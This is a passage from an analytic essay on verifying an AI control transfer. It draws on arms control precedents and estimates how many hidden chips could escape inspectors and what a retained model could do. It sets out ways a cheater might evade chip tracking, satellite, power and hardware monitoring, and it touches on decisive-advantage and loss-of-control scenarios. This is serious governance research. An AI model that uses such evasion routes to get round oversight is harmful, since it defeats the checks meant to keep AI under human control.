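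Russia later used the missile in war. Ukrainian officials said Russia had fired the 9M729 at Ukraine 23 times between August and October 2025, and that one had flown 1,200 kilometers, more than twice the old limit (Reuters, *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty*, 2025). *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium* (Liang, 2025) reports that Russia had four battalions of the missile by then, and possibly a fifth. The United States had begun sending comparable launchers abroad in 2023, nine years after its public finding. Nitze's definition required a response that denied the violator the benefit of the violation, but Russia kept the missile and the treaty ended.

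### Biological weapons after 1972

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspectors. According to the Foreign Service Journal article, the US Senate ratified it although American officials had judged throughout the negotiations that it would be hard to verify. Nixon had already ended the American offensive program in 1969, and his advisers saw little military use for such weapons. If they were right, a violation would hardly matter, so the treaty needed little verification.

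In the early 1970s the Soviet leadership created Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization that hid biological weapons work behind vaccine and drug research. The whole Soviet biological weapons program eventually employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The US government suspected a weapons accident, but the Soviet government blamed tainted meat, an explanation some Western scientists found plausible.

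Conclusive evidence came in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain. By then the treaty had been in force for more than 14 years. Britain and the United States pressed Gorbachev privately, and their experts visited four sites in January 1991. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992. An agreement on further visits broke down within a few years, and Russia has never opened its military biological institutes to foreign inspectors.

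This case is the clearest failure of the double bind. The violation was enormous, it continued for years after others suspected it, and outside monitoring never proved it. A satellite can photograph a fermentation plant but not what is growing inside. A laboratory can also regrow a stockpile from a single frozen vial, so destroying the stockpile removes only part of the capability. In this respect, pathogens resemble model weights more than missiles do.

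A strict believer in assured destruction could answer that NATO's nuclear forces still deterred the Soviet Union, but Nitze's objection to the substantive school applies here too.

### When a state says it has disarmed

South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons and had begun a seventh. It dismantled them before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and did not tell the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) about them. Building them had not violated the treaty, because South Africa had not yet joined. President F. W. de Klerk told parliament about the program in March 1993. Other governments had suspected it since at least 1977, when a Soviet satellite found what looked like a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert.

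The IAEA then had to check whether six was the true number. Technicians had shredded many weapon designs, but the enrichment plant's operating records survived. Inspectors used them to estimate how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have made, and compared this with the amount South Africa presented. They also interviewed staff and visited former weapons sites. In 1993 the agency reported no sign that South Africa had kept anything back. Its confidence depended heavily on the government's cooperation, because inspectors could ask to see another record or building whenever the figures did not match.

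The method also depended on the fact that an enrichment plant cannot produce more uranium than it takes in, so a missing kilogram leaves a gap in the accounts. Auditors could track chips the same way, by comparing the number factories shipped with the number on site. They could not do this with model weights, because someone can copy them secretly without leaving a gap.

Iraq had hidden a nuclear weapons program before the 1991 Gulf War, partly in buildings next to ones that the IAEA was inspecting. After the war the UN Security Council ordered it to declare and surrender its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles. Iraq declared some of them, and in the summer of 1991 it secretly destroyed much of the rest, without inspectors present or adequate records. It also denied having had an offensive biological program. UN inspectors cast doubt on this denial by tracing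 imports of far more bacterial growth medium than Iraq's hospitals could have used. Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had produced biological agents, and revealed more after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel defected in August.

By then Iraq had probably destroyed most or all of these weapons, but it could not prove it. Its earlier lies made its denials hard to believe, and each gap in the records looked like evidence of a hidden stockpile. Inspectors left in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and returned in late 2002. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003, and the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country afterward, found no stockpiles of biological or chemical weapons.

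Brown's double bind covers undetected cheating, but not a state that has disarmed and cannot prove it. American leaders made the error Krass had warned about when they treated the lack of proof that Iraq had disarmed as evidence that it still had weapons, and the mistake led to a war. The Iraqi government was partly responsible, since it had destroyed both the weapons and the means of showing that they were gone. A transferring party that deletes its spare copies before any witness arrives could end up in a similar position.

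Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in the fall of 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in a suburb of Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and an international operation had removed them all by June 2014. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the convention, soon found gaps in the declaration. Syria amended it repeatedly, but inspectors kept finding traces of undeclared agents.

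In April 2017 sarin killed scores of people in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun. Within days the United States fired cruise missiles at a Syrian air base, and a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW later held the Syrian government responsible for the attack. OPCW members suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021. Full cooperation became possible only after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024 and the new authorities invited the inspectors in.

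The sarin threatened no foreign army, so it was hardly significant by Nitze's definition, but it clearly was to the people of Khan Shaykhun. The case also shows that even a high rate of disarmament may give little protection. If Syria had surrendered 99 percent of its chemicals, it would still have had about 13 tonnes.

### Where the double bind held

| Case | What the state kept or built | Time before discovery | How it came to light | Militarily significant? | Double bind |
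|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk radar | One large radar | Nearly 4 years from approval | Satellite | Not by itself | Held for detection, not deterrence |
| SS-23s | 72 missiles held by allies | About 4 years from transfer | East German announcement | Barely | Held in part: missed, but small |
| Soviet biological weapons | A national program | Over 14 years to conclusive proof | Defector | Yes | Failed |
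| 9M729 | Four or more battalions | Suspected by 2008, declared in 2014 | US intelligence | Disputed | Held for detection, failed on response |
| South Africa | Six weapons, later dismantled | Over a decade | Its own president | Yes | No test: outside the treaty |
| Iraq after 1991 | Past biological program hidden; weapons mostly destroyed | About 4 years | Import records, defector | Little after 1991 | No test: little or nothing left to find |
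| Syria | Undeclared chemical agents | Months to first doubts, over 3 years to the attack | Sampling, then use | Against civilians | Failed |

The double bind worked best for the Krasnoyarsk radar, which was large, took years to build and was useless until finished. The 9M729 missile also needed flight tests that American intelligence could follow. Soviet biologists and Syrian chemists could do dangerous work inside ordinary buildings, and people learned of it from a defector, a laboratory sample or a death. In both cases, the smallest violation that mattered (*S*) was much smaller than the smallest that outsiders could reliably detect in time (*V*).

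Brown's claim that cheating would not be worth the risk held up less well than his claim about detection. Soviet and Russian leaders approved all four violations in the table, two of them on a very large scale. The double bind may have discouraged other violations, but there would be no record of them.

### The wider record

These seven cases are famous because something went wrong or nearly did, so they may give too gloomy a picture. Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) reviews three types of nuclear agreement, which stop other states from acquiring weapons, limit the American and Russian arsenals, or ban tests. For each type, the strongest verification system in wide use had no known major failure. These systems were IAEA inspections under an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access beyond declared nuclear sites; the inspections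 and data exchanges of the INF, START and New START treaties; and the global network of sensors that detects nuclear tests. That network detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear explosions.

Earlier, weaker verification systems did worse. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities under the older IAEA agreements, which were designed mainly to check declared sites. Inspectors missed these facilities, but outsiders discovered each program or the state abandoned it before it produced a weapon. Governments adopted the Additional Protocol mainly because Iraq had nearly succeeded before 1991. Baker points out that all the strongest systems followed weaker ones.

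The clean record is limited evidence that verification works, because the strongest systems have faced at most a few known attempts at serious violation. A system with only a 50 percent chance of catching each violation would still catch three out of three one time in eight. Baker calls the Additional Protocol nearly untested against secret weapons work. In Iran, the one known exception, inspectors found traces of undeclared activity at three sites, but other governments had told them about at least some of those sites. As far as anyone knows, neither Washington nor Moscow ever tried to keep far more strategic weapons than the treaties allowed. Baker also treats the 9M729 missile as the only allegation of secret, serious noncompliance under the three arms treaties, though the SS-23 missiles, which the INF system missed, arguably count too.

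In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues at Uppsala University measured how much verification 31 arms control agreements provide, scoring them from 0 to 100 on six variables. The number of verification mechanisms and the depth of inspectors' access counted most, followed by whether inspections start automatically and how much of a weapon's life cycle they cover. Provisions for national technical means and the independence of the inspectors counted least. On average, treaties covering high-risk weapons scored 13.97 points higher than those covering low-risk ones.

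Many treaties did not fit this pattern. START scored 58.69, New START 56.84 and the INF Treaty 53.74, while the Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.82. The Open Skies Treaty, which allowed observation flights, scored 36.47, above the average for high-risk treaties. Wan and colleagues attribute the exceptions more to politics than to the danger of the weapons. The two superpowers could each demand strict inspection of the other and had equal reason to want it. Treaties among many states usually had weaker verification, even for equally dangerous weapons. A joint custodian with many members might face the same difficulty.

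The scores measure what the treaties' texts provide for, not how often inspectors caught cheating. The weights are also a matter of judgment, and the researchers built a tool that lets users change them. The INF Treaty has the third-highest score they report, yet the SS-23 and 9M729 cases both arose under it. Its inspectors could visit only declared sites, and their right to inspect expired in 2001, before Russia began testing the 9M729. The Biological Weapons Convention's very low score fits its history better.

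Undiscovered violations are missing from both studies. Baker acknowledges this but gives two reasons to think that few nuclear programs have stayed secret. States that want a bomb for deterrence or prestige have to let others know about it, and new leaders sometimes reveal what their predecessors hid. Israel and South Africa were slow to announce their weapons, but they are only 2 of the 10 states that have acquired them. Baker's first reason would apply less to a retained model, because its holder could use it for research, planning or intrusion into computer networks without telling anyone it existed.

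## When would one retained model be militarily significant?

The illegal Soviet radar and the undeclared SS-23 missiles did little harm, partly because the United States still had thousands of nuclear weapons. Jerome Wiesner, later Kennedy's science adviser, asked how much inspection two hostile states would need as they gave up such weapons.

### The Wiesner curve

Wiesner imagined that the two states would disarm in steps. After a small first cut, each could still destroy the other, so a hidden reserve would change little and light inspection would be enough. After many more cuts, the same reserve could give its owner a large advantage. SIPRI gives the example of ten secret nuclear weapons, which are far more significant next to a permitted force of 50 than next to one of 5,000. They would add 20 percent to the smaller force and 0.2 percent to the larger. In Wiesner's graph, as the permitted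 number of weapons falls, the acceptable uncertainty falls and the amount of inspection rises. He gave the axes no units and ended the curve at a small remaining force rather than zero.

In an essay for Daedalus' *Arms Control* (1960), Wiesner roughly estimated that inspectors who relied only on physical evidence of past production might misjudge a stockpile by 50 to 500 large nuclear weapons. Yet he suggested that each side could at first keep a deterrent of only 100 to 400. A cheater's hidden stock might therefore have been larger than the entire permitted force. Wiesner could accept this because each side's missiles would be in protected underground bases or in submarines, where a surprise attack could not destroy them all. He wanted to keep this deterrent at least until people had considerable confidence in the inspectors.

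The ratio of hidden to permitted weapons is therefore only a rough guide to the danger, which also depends on whether the other side's weapons would survive an attack. Five hundred hidden missiles are less dangerous if the other side's two hundred would survive, and even ten may be very dangerous if those two hundred would be destroyed.

Krass thought the curve was almost certainly wrong as a general description, partly because it counted weapons but ignored their quality. The United States did not have many more nuclear weapons in 1984 than in 1960, but they were far more accurate and reliable and much harder to destroy. He also doubted that governments judged violations by their military effect, since many had come to fear even small advantages held by the other side.

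Krass's most basic objection was to Wiesner's assumption that the two states would distrust each other as much at the end of the process as at the beginning. Richard Falk, a scholar of international law, had answered in 1965 that disarmament would almost certainly change how states saw each other, and that if it did not, the process would soon stop. Krass added that both arsenals had grown since 1961. By Wiesner's reasoning, demands for inspection should have eased, but they had become stricter.

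This history is good evidence that the curve does not predict what governments will ask for. It is weaker evidence about what they need, because a government with a huge arsenal can easily demand more inspection than its safety requires. Falk's objection also depends on disarmament taking years. A one-step transfer of control would leave no time for trust to grow, though a staged transfer, like Baruch's plan, might leave enough. Krass's point about quality applies strongly to AI, where one copy of the best model may be worth more than a thousand copies of a weaker one.

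### Two standards for the same metal

In the mid-1980s, experts applied two very different standards to plutonium and highly enriched uranium, the materials that make a nuclear explosion possible. The looser standard came from von Hippel and Levi's proposed ban on producing these materials for weapons, which tolerated secret production of up to 10 percent of the US stockpile over ten years. They and David Albright restated the idea in *Stopping the Production of Fissile Materials for Weapons* (Scientific American, 1985), which considered verification adequate if it could reveal, within a few years, any secret activity that enlarged a superpower's stockpile by more than 1 percent a year.

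They estimated that the American weapons stockpile contained at least 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and about 100 tonnes of plutonium. The 1 percent limit came to about five tonnes of uranium or one tonne of plutonium a year, enough for hundreds of warheads. But this was only about a tenth of past peak production rates, and they doubted that either superpower would risk exposure for so small a gain.

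The IAEA used a much stricter standard in countries that had promised not to build nuclear weapons. Its safeguards were designed to detect, within days or months, the diversion of 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium, either enough for one bomb. A tonne of plutonium is 125 times the IAEA's amount, and five tonnes of uranium is 200 times. Another bomb's worth of the same material made almost no difference to a superpower, but it would turn a country with no bombs into a nuclear power.

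A full control transfer allows the transferring party to keep no models, so the IAEA's standard looks like the closer precedent. Krass pointed out that if Wiesner's curve continued to zero, the acceptable uncertainty would also have to be zero or close to it, and the amount of inspection would become intolerable.

Fetter (1998) was less pessimistic in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*. He wrote that nobody could say in general whether one hidden weapon or a hundred would be significant in a disarmed world, or whether a day or a year would be timely warning. He proposed working out what verification could achieve, then asking what political conditions and safeguards would make that good enough. A fairly low standard might be enough if other states were able and willing to punish a violator, or if everyone expected the violator's advantage to be short-lived. A higher standard would be needed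 if there were aggressive states with technical skill, or if a breakthrough made weapon materials easier to get in secret.

Unlike nuclear disarmament, a control transfer leaves the custodian with the models. If every state gives up its nuclear weapons, whoever hides one has a monopoly. A retained copy of a model, however, is initially no better than the custodian's own, and the custodian probably has far more chips to run it on. The custodian's models could therefore serve the same purpose as Wiesner's surviving deterrent, provided the custodian can use them quickly to defend its members. A joint body that needs a vote of all its members before responding to a cyberattack would be a much weaker safeguard than its stock of chips suggests.

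### One warhead or a whole arsenal?

A state that wants to threaten a hundred targets needs about a hundred warheads, each with its own plutonium, but someone with a model's weights can copy them as often as they like at almost no cost, and use does not wear them out. In this respect, a retained model is closer to an arsenal than to a warhead. Wiesner wrote that a newly invented weapon must still be developed and tested, and usually produced in substantial quantity, before it is a serious threat. The developers of a retained model have already done most of this work, and its holder can make more copies in minutes.

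But the number of copies that can run at once depends on the number of chips. A model with a trillion parameters needs at least 25 of Nvidia's H100 chips to hold it in memory. To produce one token, a short piece of text, it performs about two operations per parameter, or 2 × 10<sup>12</sup>. An H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, but generating text often uses chips inefficiently. If only a tenth of that capacity is used, each chip produces about 50 tokens a second, roughly enough for one AI agent working without pause. Ten thousand chips would then support about 10,000 agents. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, which would allow several times as many agents.

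Some dangerous uses might need far fewer chips. Suppose, for illustration, that a model could find a weakness in a rival's encryption in 60 hours using $100,000 of computing. If an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, the work would take fewer than 700 chips.

A state that found such a weakness could keep it secret and read its rivals' messages. That would be a serious intelligence advantage, but it would not by itself let the state win a war or stop its rivals from retaliating.

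A militarily significant violation is one that changes what the parties could do to each other. A retained model meets this test if its holder could use it to do something the others could not prevent or undo with the models, chips and weapons they have. A model on a drive in a safe does not meet the test yet. Whether it could meet it later depends on how many chips its holder can get, how far ahead the custodian is by then, and how much the model can help improve itself.

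### What the hidden chips could do

Aaron Scher works on technical governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person. He and his colleagues have drafted an international agreement for this purpose, under which inspectors would locate and monitor most of the world's AI chips. Scher guesses that the inspectors would miss between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents. He says nobody knows the true number, and he expects it to shrink as hidden chips wear out.

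The yearly output of the hidden chips is a simple product. A year has about 3.15 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds. If each chip performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and a training run uses 40 percent of that capacity, then *N* chips perform

*N* × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10<sup>7</sup> ≈ *N* × 1.26 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations a year.

This gives about 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations for 10,000 chips and 6.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> for 500,000.

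AI companies seldom publish the size of their training runs, so comparisons rely on outside estimates. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>. Epoch also found that the largest runs were growing four- to fivefold a year. If that growth continued, the largest runs of late 2026 would use roughly 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations, though this extrapolation could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

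| Hidden H100-equivalents | Operations in a year | Time to match GPT-4's training | Time to match Grok 4's training | Time for a run of 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 2 months | 4 years | 32 years |
| 100,000 | 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 6 days | 5 months | 3 years |
| 500,000 | 6.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 1 day | 1 month | 8 months |

If the number of hidden chips is at the low end of Scher's guess, a cheater could not train a current frontier model from scratch in any useful time, but at the high end it could do so in less than a year. This uncertainty therefore matters more here than any plausible error in the other figures.

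The calculation probably overstates what one cheater could do. Scher's guess covers all the chips that inspectors would miss, which might belong to many owners in several countries. A training run also needs fast connections between its chips, so 100,000 chips spread across fifty buildings would achieve less than the table suggests.

In another way it understates the danger, because the holder of a retained model can skip the original training run and spend all their computing capacity on running or improving the model. Ten thousand chips would take decades to reproduce a frontier model, but they could run a stolen or retained one immediately. Retained weights are therefore most valuable to someone with a modest number of chips. A cheater with 500,000 chips and the necessary data and staff could train a comparable model anyway, so even a perfect search for weights would not remove the threat.

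The hidden chips would be a small share of the custodian's by Wiesner's ratio, but that share could become more important over time. If the custodian holds 10 million H100-equivalents, a round number chosen for illustration, the hidden chips would equal between 0.1 and 5 percent of that total. Even the larger share is below the 10 percent over ten years that von Hippel and Levi were willing to tolerate. However, extra plutonium only adds to a stockpile and does not help anyone invent a better bomb, while hidden chips running a capable model might help their owner build a better model.

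### How quickly a copy goes out of date

On the day of the handover, the custodian and the holder of a retained copy have equally good models. If the custodian continues development, it gains a lead that grows at a rate that depends on how quickly its models become more efficient. Suppose, for illustration, that each year the custodian needs only a tenth as much computing capacity as the year before to do the same work.

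If efficiency improved tenfold each year, a holder who ran the copy unchanged on 500,000 hidden chips would quickly fall behind. The custodian could match that work with 50,000 chips after one year and 5,000 after two. If efficiency only doubled each year, the custodian would still need 125,000 chips after two years, so the copy would keep more of its value.

The same progress helps a holder who can learn the new methods. If researchers publish them, or a spy steals them, the same hidden chips can do more work each year. A limit on unmonitored chips that seems safe at the handover could then become too loose, and the custodian would have to lower it regularly. Keeping the custodian's own methods secret would slow this process, although its members might want to see those methods.

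If the custodian instead stops development, as Scher and his colleagues want, the retained copy would remain as good as any model in the world. If a secret project makes its models four times as efficient in a year while an active custodian achieves the tenfold gain assumed above, the project falls behind by a factor of 2.5. If the custodian has stopped, the same project moves ahead by a factor of four. A halt would reduce some dangers, but it would make a retained model more significant and so require better verification.

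The custodian could reduce this problem by continuing research in secret, though that would undermine the halt. It could also improve its defenses without changing its models, but good defenses might need better models.

The military value of a retained model also depends on which models remain legal for everyone. In late 2026, the best models whose weights anyone could download were some months behind the leading closed ones. If an agreement left such models in circulation, a state that retained a model would be ahead by only those months. If the agreement removed them, even a fairly old copy could be much better than anything available to other states outside the custodian.

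### AI systems as AI researchers

The holder's best hope of catching up with an active custodian would be to have the retained model improve itself. Improving a model once required a large staff of rare experts. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people are relevant to frontier development. A model that can do their work reduces the need to recruit them, and the holder can run as many copies as the available chips allow.

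Research also needs experiments. Scher cites an analysis that found researchers had developed around half of the ideas behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less than 8 H100-equivalents of computing capacity. Ten thousand hidden chips would support 1,250 experiments of that size at once. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, and some of the most important improvements bring their full benefit only at a large scale. So someone with few chips could find many promising ideas without knowing which would work in a frontier model. Scher says it is not publicly established how far a shortage of computing capacity limits frontier research.

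If chips are the main limit, the custodian should stay ahead, because it has far more of them. If good ideas matter more, a retained model with a modest number of chips might keep pace, or even overtake a custodian that manages its research badly.

How much of the research a model could do by itself depends on when its developers built it. According to Scher, frontier AI companies in 2026 were working to automate the work of their engineers and researchers, but people remained important. He expects the balance to shift substantially within several years. He thinks AI systems will probably do a large share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time an international agreement takes effect.

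This kind of automation could help either side. An active custodian with automated researchers and millions of chips would make a retained copy obsolete sooner, but a secret project could use automation to replace experts who are hard to recruit and might reveal the project.

A retained model would help a secret project most under a halt that made frontier research a crime. Scher expects such a law to cut total effort on this research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, because most people and companies obey the law and investors would withdraw. He calls the figure speculative, and it depends on whether people believe governments will enforce the ban. A capable retained model would weaken this protection, since its holder would need fewer people willing to break the law.

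If Scher is right about the direction of change, a model retained in 2026 could speed up a secret research project but would still need skilled people to direct it, while a model retained a few years later might not need them. The significance of a retained copy therefore depends heavily on when the handover happens, and a standard that is adequate for a 2026 model may be too lenient for a 2028 model.

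### Can a lead in AI become decisive?

A holder who catches up with the custodian or moves ahead has a lead, but that lead is dangerous mainly if it lasts long enough to give the holder an advantage that others cannot reverse. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare their large training runs. He argues that such an agreement is plausible if neither side expects a small, temporary lead to produce a lasting monopoly. He also thinks a large enough lead could give the first mover a durable and decisive advantage.

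People who expect a decisive advantage usually start their argument with AI research. A better model does better research, which produces a still better model, so the leader pulls further ahead instead of meeting diminishing returns. The leader could then use its models to break into rivals' computer networks, slow their AI projects, or find ways to disable their weapons. If it did this before its rivals understood what was happening, they might never catch up. On this view, a lead of a few months could be enough, and a single retained model could be as significant as a hidden nuclear arsenal in a disarmed world.

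One retained model may not be militarily significant if rivals can catch up quickly. Wiesner observed in Daedalus that new technical ideas tend to appear in many places at about the same time, because they depend on the same advances in science. If AI research follows this pattern, rivals will soon find the leader's methods. The leader would also need time to turn a model's designs into weapons. A model may design a missile defense in a week, but people or robots still have to build and test the interceptors. Meanwhile, a rival's submarines would still be at sea, and its leaders could still order a nuclear attack.

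The obvious historical comparison is the American nuclear monopoly, which lasted from 1945 until the first Soviet test in 1949. The United States did not turn this monopoly into lasting control, even though the weapon was enormously powerful. According to SIPRI, Secretary of War Henry Stimson at first hoped the monopoly would let the United States coerce the Soviet Union into accepting American plans for the postwar world. Before the end of 1945 he had lost faith in this idea and proposed sharing information on atomic energy instead.

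The comparison has limits. Atomic bombs could not design better atomic bombs, so the American lead did not compound. The United States also had few bombs at first and chose not to attack the Soviet program. A government with a large lead in AI might be able to hinder its rivals quietly, without starting a war, and would face a weaker moral barrier to doing so.

The two sides disagree mainly about whether ideas or physical resources limit how fast AI improves. If each improvement still needs large experiments, new chips and new factories, then a secret project on 10,000 chips could not quickly gain a decisive advantage over a custodian with millions. It could probably achieve at most a period of successful espionage or sabotage, which is serious but reversible. If a model can improve itself mainly through better ideas, the custodian's advantage in chips gives much less protection. Even then,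 the holder would have to turn a better model into power over a nuclear-armed rival, and it is unclear how quickly any state could do that.

The holder's lead is the wrong measure for people who mainly worry about loss of control. Scher's paper starts from the concern that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. A secret project that built such a system by accident would endanger everyone, including its owner, even if it had never been ahead of the custodian. Mutual deterrence gives little protection against this, because the project's leaders would not expect or intend it.

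Belief in a decisive advantage also affects which states would agree to a transfer. Daley points out that the leading state has little incentive to accept monitoring if it thinks its lead will be decisive, while a state that expects to fall behind may welcome it. The same holds more strongly for handing over the models. If a state known to think its lead will be decisive signs anyway, it may fear losing control of its own systems, or it may plan to keep a copy. The other parties should therefore use a higher initial suspicion *p* in the formula for a search that finds nothing. This is also the case where a missed copy would do the most damage.

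## Would a retained model be found and answered in time?

Even a militarily significant violation does little lasting harm if the other parties find it and cancel its benefit early enough. For a retained model, they succeed if

time to detection + response time < time to decisive use.

Time to detection runs from when the transferring party breaks the agreement to when the others find the retained model. Response time runs from that discovery until they have cancelled the advantage the model gives. Time to decisive use also starts at the breach, and it ends when the transferring party has gained an advantage that the others cannot reverse. If decisive use takes 12 months and a response takes three, the others must find the model within nine months. Finding it in the tenth month would prove the cheating but leave too little time to prevent the harm.

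Both Cold War standards required detection in time for an effective response, but neither specified how many months that was. Nuclear inspectors needed a figure to decide how often to visit each plant.

### Timely detection in nuclear safeguards

The IAEA starts from a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, its term for roughly one bomb's worth. It then estimates the "conversion time", which is how long a state would need to turn the material into a bomb's metal parts. The 2022 edition of its safeguards glossary gives these figures:

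| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| The same materials in oxides and other unirradiated compounds | Same | 1–3 weeks |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | Same | 1–3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 percent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

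The conversion times are deliberately pessimistic. They assume that the state already has the necessary facilities, has tested its methods and has built every other part of the bomb. They leave out only the time needed to move the material and assemble the weapon.

According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, detection time should roughly match conversion time, so a store of plutonium metal needs far more frequent checks than one of low-enriched fuel. The IAEA may accept a longer detection time in a state where it has found no sign of undeclared material or activities. Inspectors also have to allow for the possibility that a state might take a significant quantity all at once, which an interim inspection could reveal, or remove a little at a time, which should eventually show up in the plant's accounts.

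If detection takes as long as conversion, no time remains for a response. A well-prepared state that took plutonium metal could have its bomb parts ready on the day inspectors noticed the loss. Matching detection time to conversion time is still a useful rule, because few states would have everything else ready and a first bomb would not give them an arsenal. A custodian that expects a retained model to become decisive would have less margin, so it should subtract the time it needs to respond from the conversion time and aim to detect a violation within what remains.

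A similar table for AI would have to count chips, since anyone with the weights can copy them. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, explain that nuclear monitoring focuses on the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, which requires large or detectable facilities, because the final work on a weapon may need only a small laboratory. Advanced chips are likewise the hardest part of an AI project to make in secret.

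The column for conversion time would be much harder to fill in. Engineers have built many bombs and know how long each step takes. Someone with chips ready could load a retained model in minutes. But nobody knows how long it would take a state to gain a decisive advantage with the model, because no state has ever done it.

### Looking for hidden chips

To use a retained model, its holder must either run it on chips that inspectors don't know about or misuse chips they do know about. To find unknown chips, inspectors can follow sales records or search for the buildings that house them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends relying mainly on the records, because few companies make advanced chips and better distributed training methods may let many scattered data centers work as one.

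Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that researchers had used public records to trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could reduce the number of untraced chips to roughly a million, which would put a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster. But an owner's name doesn't reveal a chip's location. The researchers had identified the facilities housing only 15 percent of the chips, though they had looked only for large sites.

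Governments could do better with access to the manufacturers' records. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* is a scenario in which the United States and China regulate AI together. The project's forecasters estimate that the two countries could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). If inspectors also controlled new production, they would have to search for old chips only once, when the agreement began.

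Chip smuggling is a reason to doubt that the records are so complete. Epoch AI estimates, with 90 percent confidence, that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China in violation of US export controls by the end of 2025. Its median estimate is about 3 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, twice the share that the *Plan A* forecasters expect to stay hidden. A joint search would probably find some of these chips, but a government that knew where they were could leave them out of its declaration.

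A large data center is hard to conceal because it has to get rid of its heat. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect sites above about 10 megawatts, which hold about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Such a site would fit in a 2,000-square-meter building, where a large array of cooling towers looks out of place. A site one-tenth that size can use air-cooled equipment like that found on hospitals and supermarkets. A facility with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-meter container. In one test, a program that classified satellite images recognized every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. The 10,000-chip figure rests on that single test, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

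Satellite images show construction particularly well. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* focuses on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, where analysts can follow the growth of data halls, substations and rows of backup generators over months. Analysts cannot see the chips inside, and they may not recognize a smaller site in an existing building. So a state might avoid detection by running a retained model in an old warehouse instead of building a large new data center, which analysts might notice before it opens.

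Electricity records become less useful at about the same size. Data centers draw steady power day and night, as do cryptocurrency mines and some factories, but most commercial buildings do not. Outside researchers estimated that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to check one by one. But a site with 100 H100-equivalents draws about 100 kilowatts, and millions of mid-sized commercial customers each draw as much.

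These estimates assume that nobody is hiding the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a secret facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger size would be hard to conceal. Even the smaller size could run thousands of AI agents.

### Monitoring declared chips

A cheater might instead run the retained model on declared chips and disguise the work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), describes six largely independent "layers" of verification. The layers are meant for activities that use thousands of chips for months, so a smaller operation might escape all six.

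| Layer | What it could reveal | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Records of what each chip has done | Inspectors may not trust the supplier; older chips may need replacing | Some features are common, but a state could probably defeat them |
| Taps on the network between chips | Data traffic that does not fit the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Needs development |
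| Analog sensors, such as power meters | Computing that the declared work does not explain | Analysts probably need a separate, trusted set of chips | Needs development |
| Whistleblower programs | Hidden sites or false declarations | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are | Ready |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between accounts | Staff may lie successfully | Ready |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites or false declarations | Other states find the evidence hard to check | In use |

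Baker and colleagues found a plausible way around every problem they identified, but they expect that cheaters could evade the three technical layers until engineers make substantial progress.

Harack, Trager and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford. They judge that states cannot verify compliance with rules about data center computing today, but could after about five years of serious effort. They judge agreements to pool AI resources to be verifiable already, because a joint institution can show its members how it uses what they contribute. That would reassure members about the custodian's conduct, but it would not help them detect a copy of the model that the transferring party had kept.

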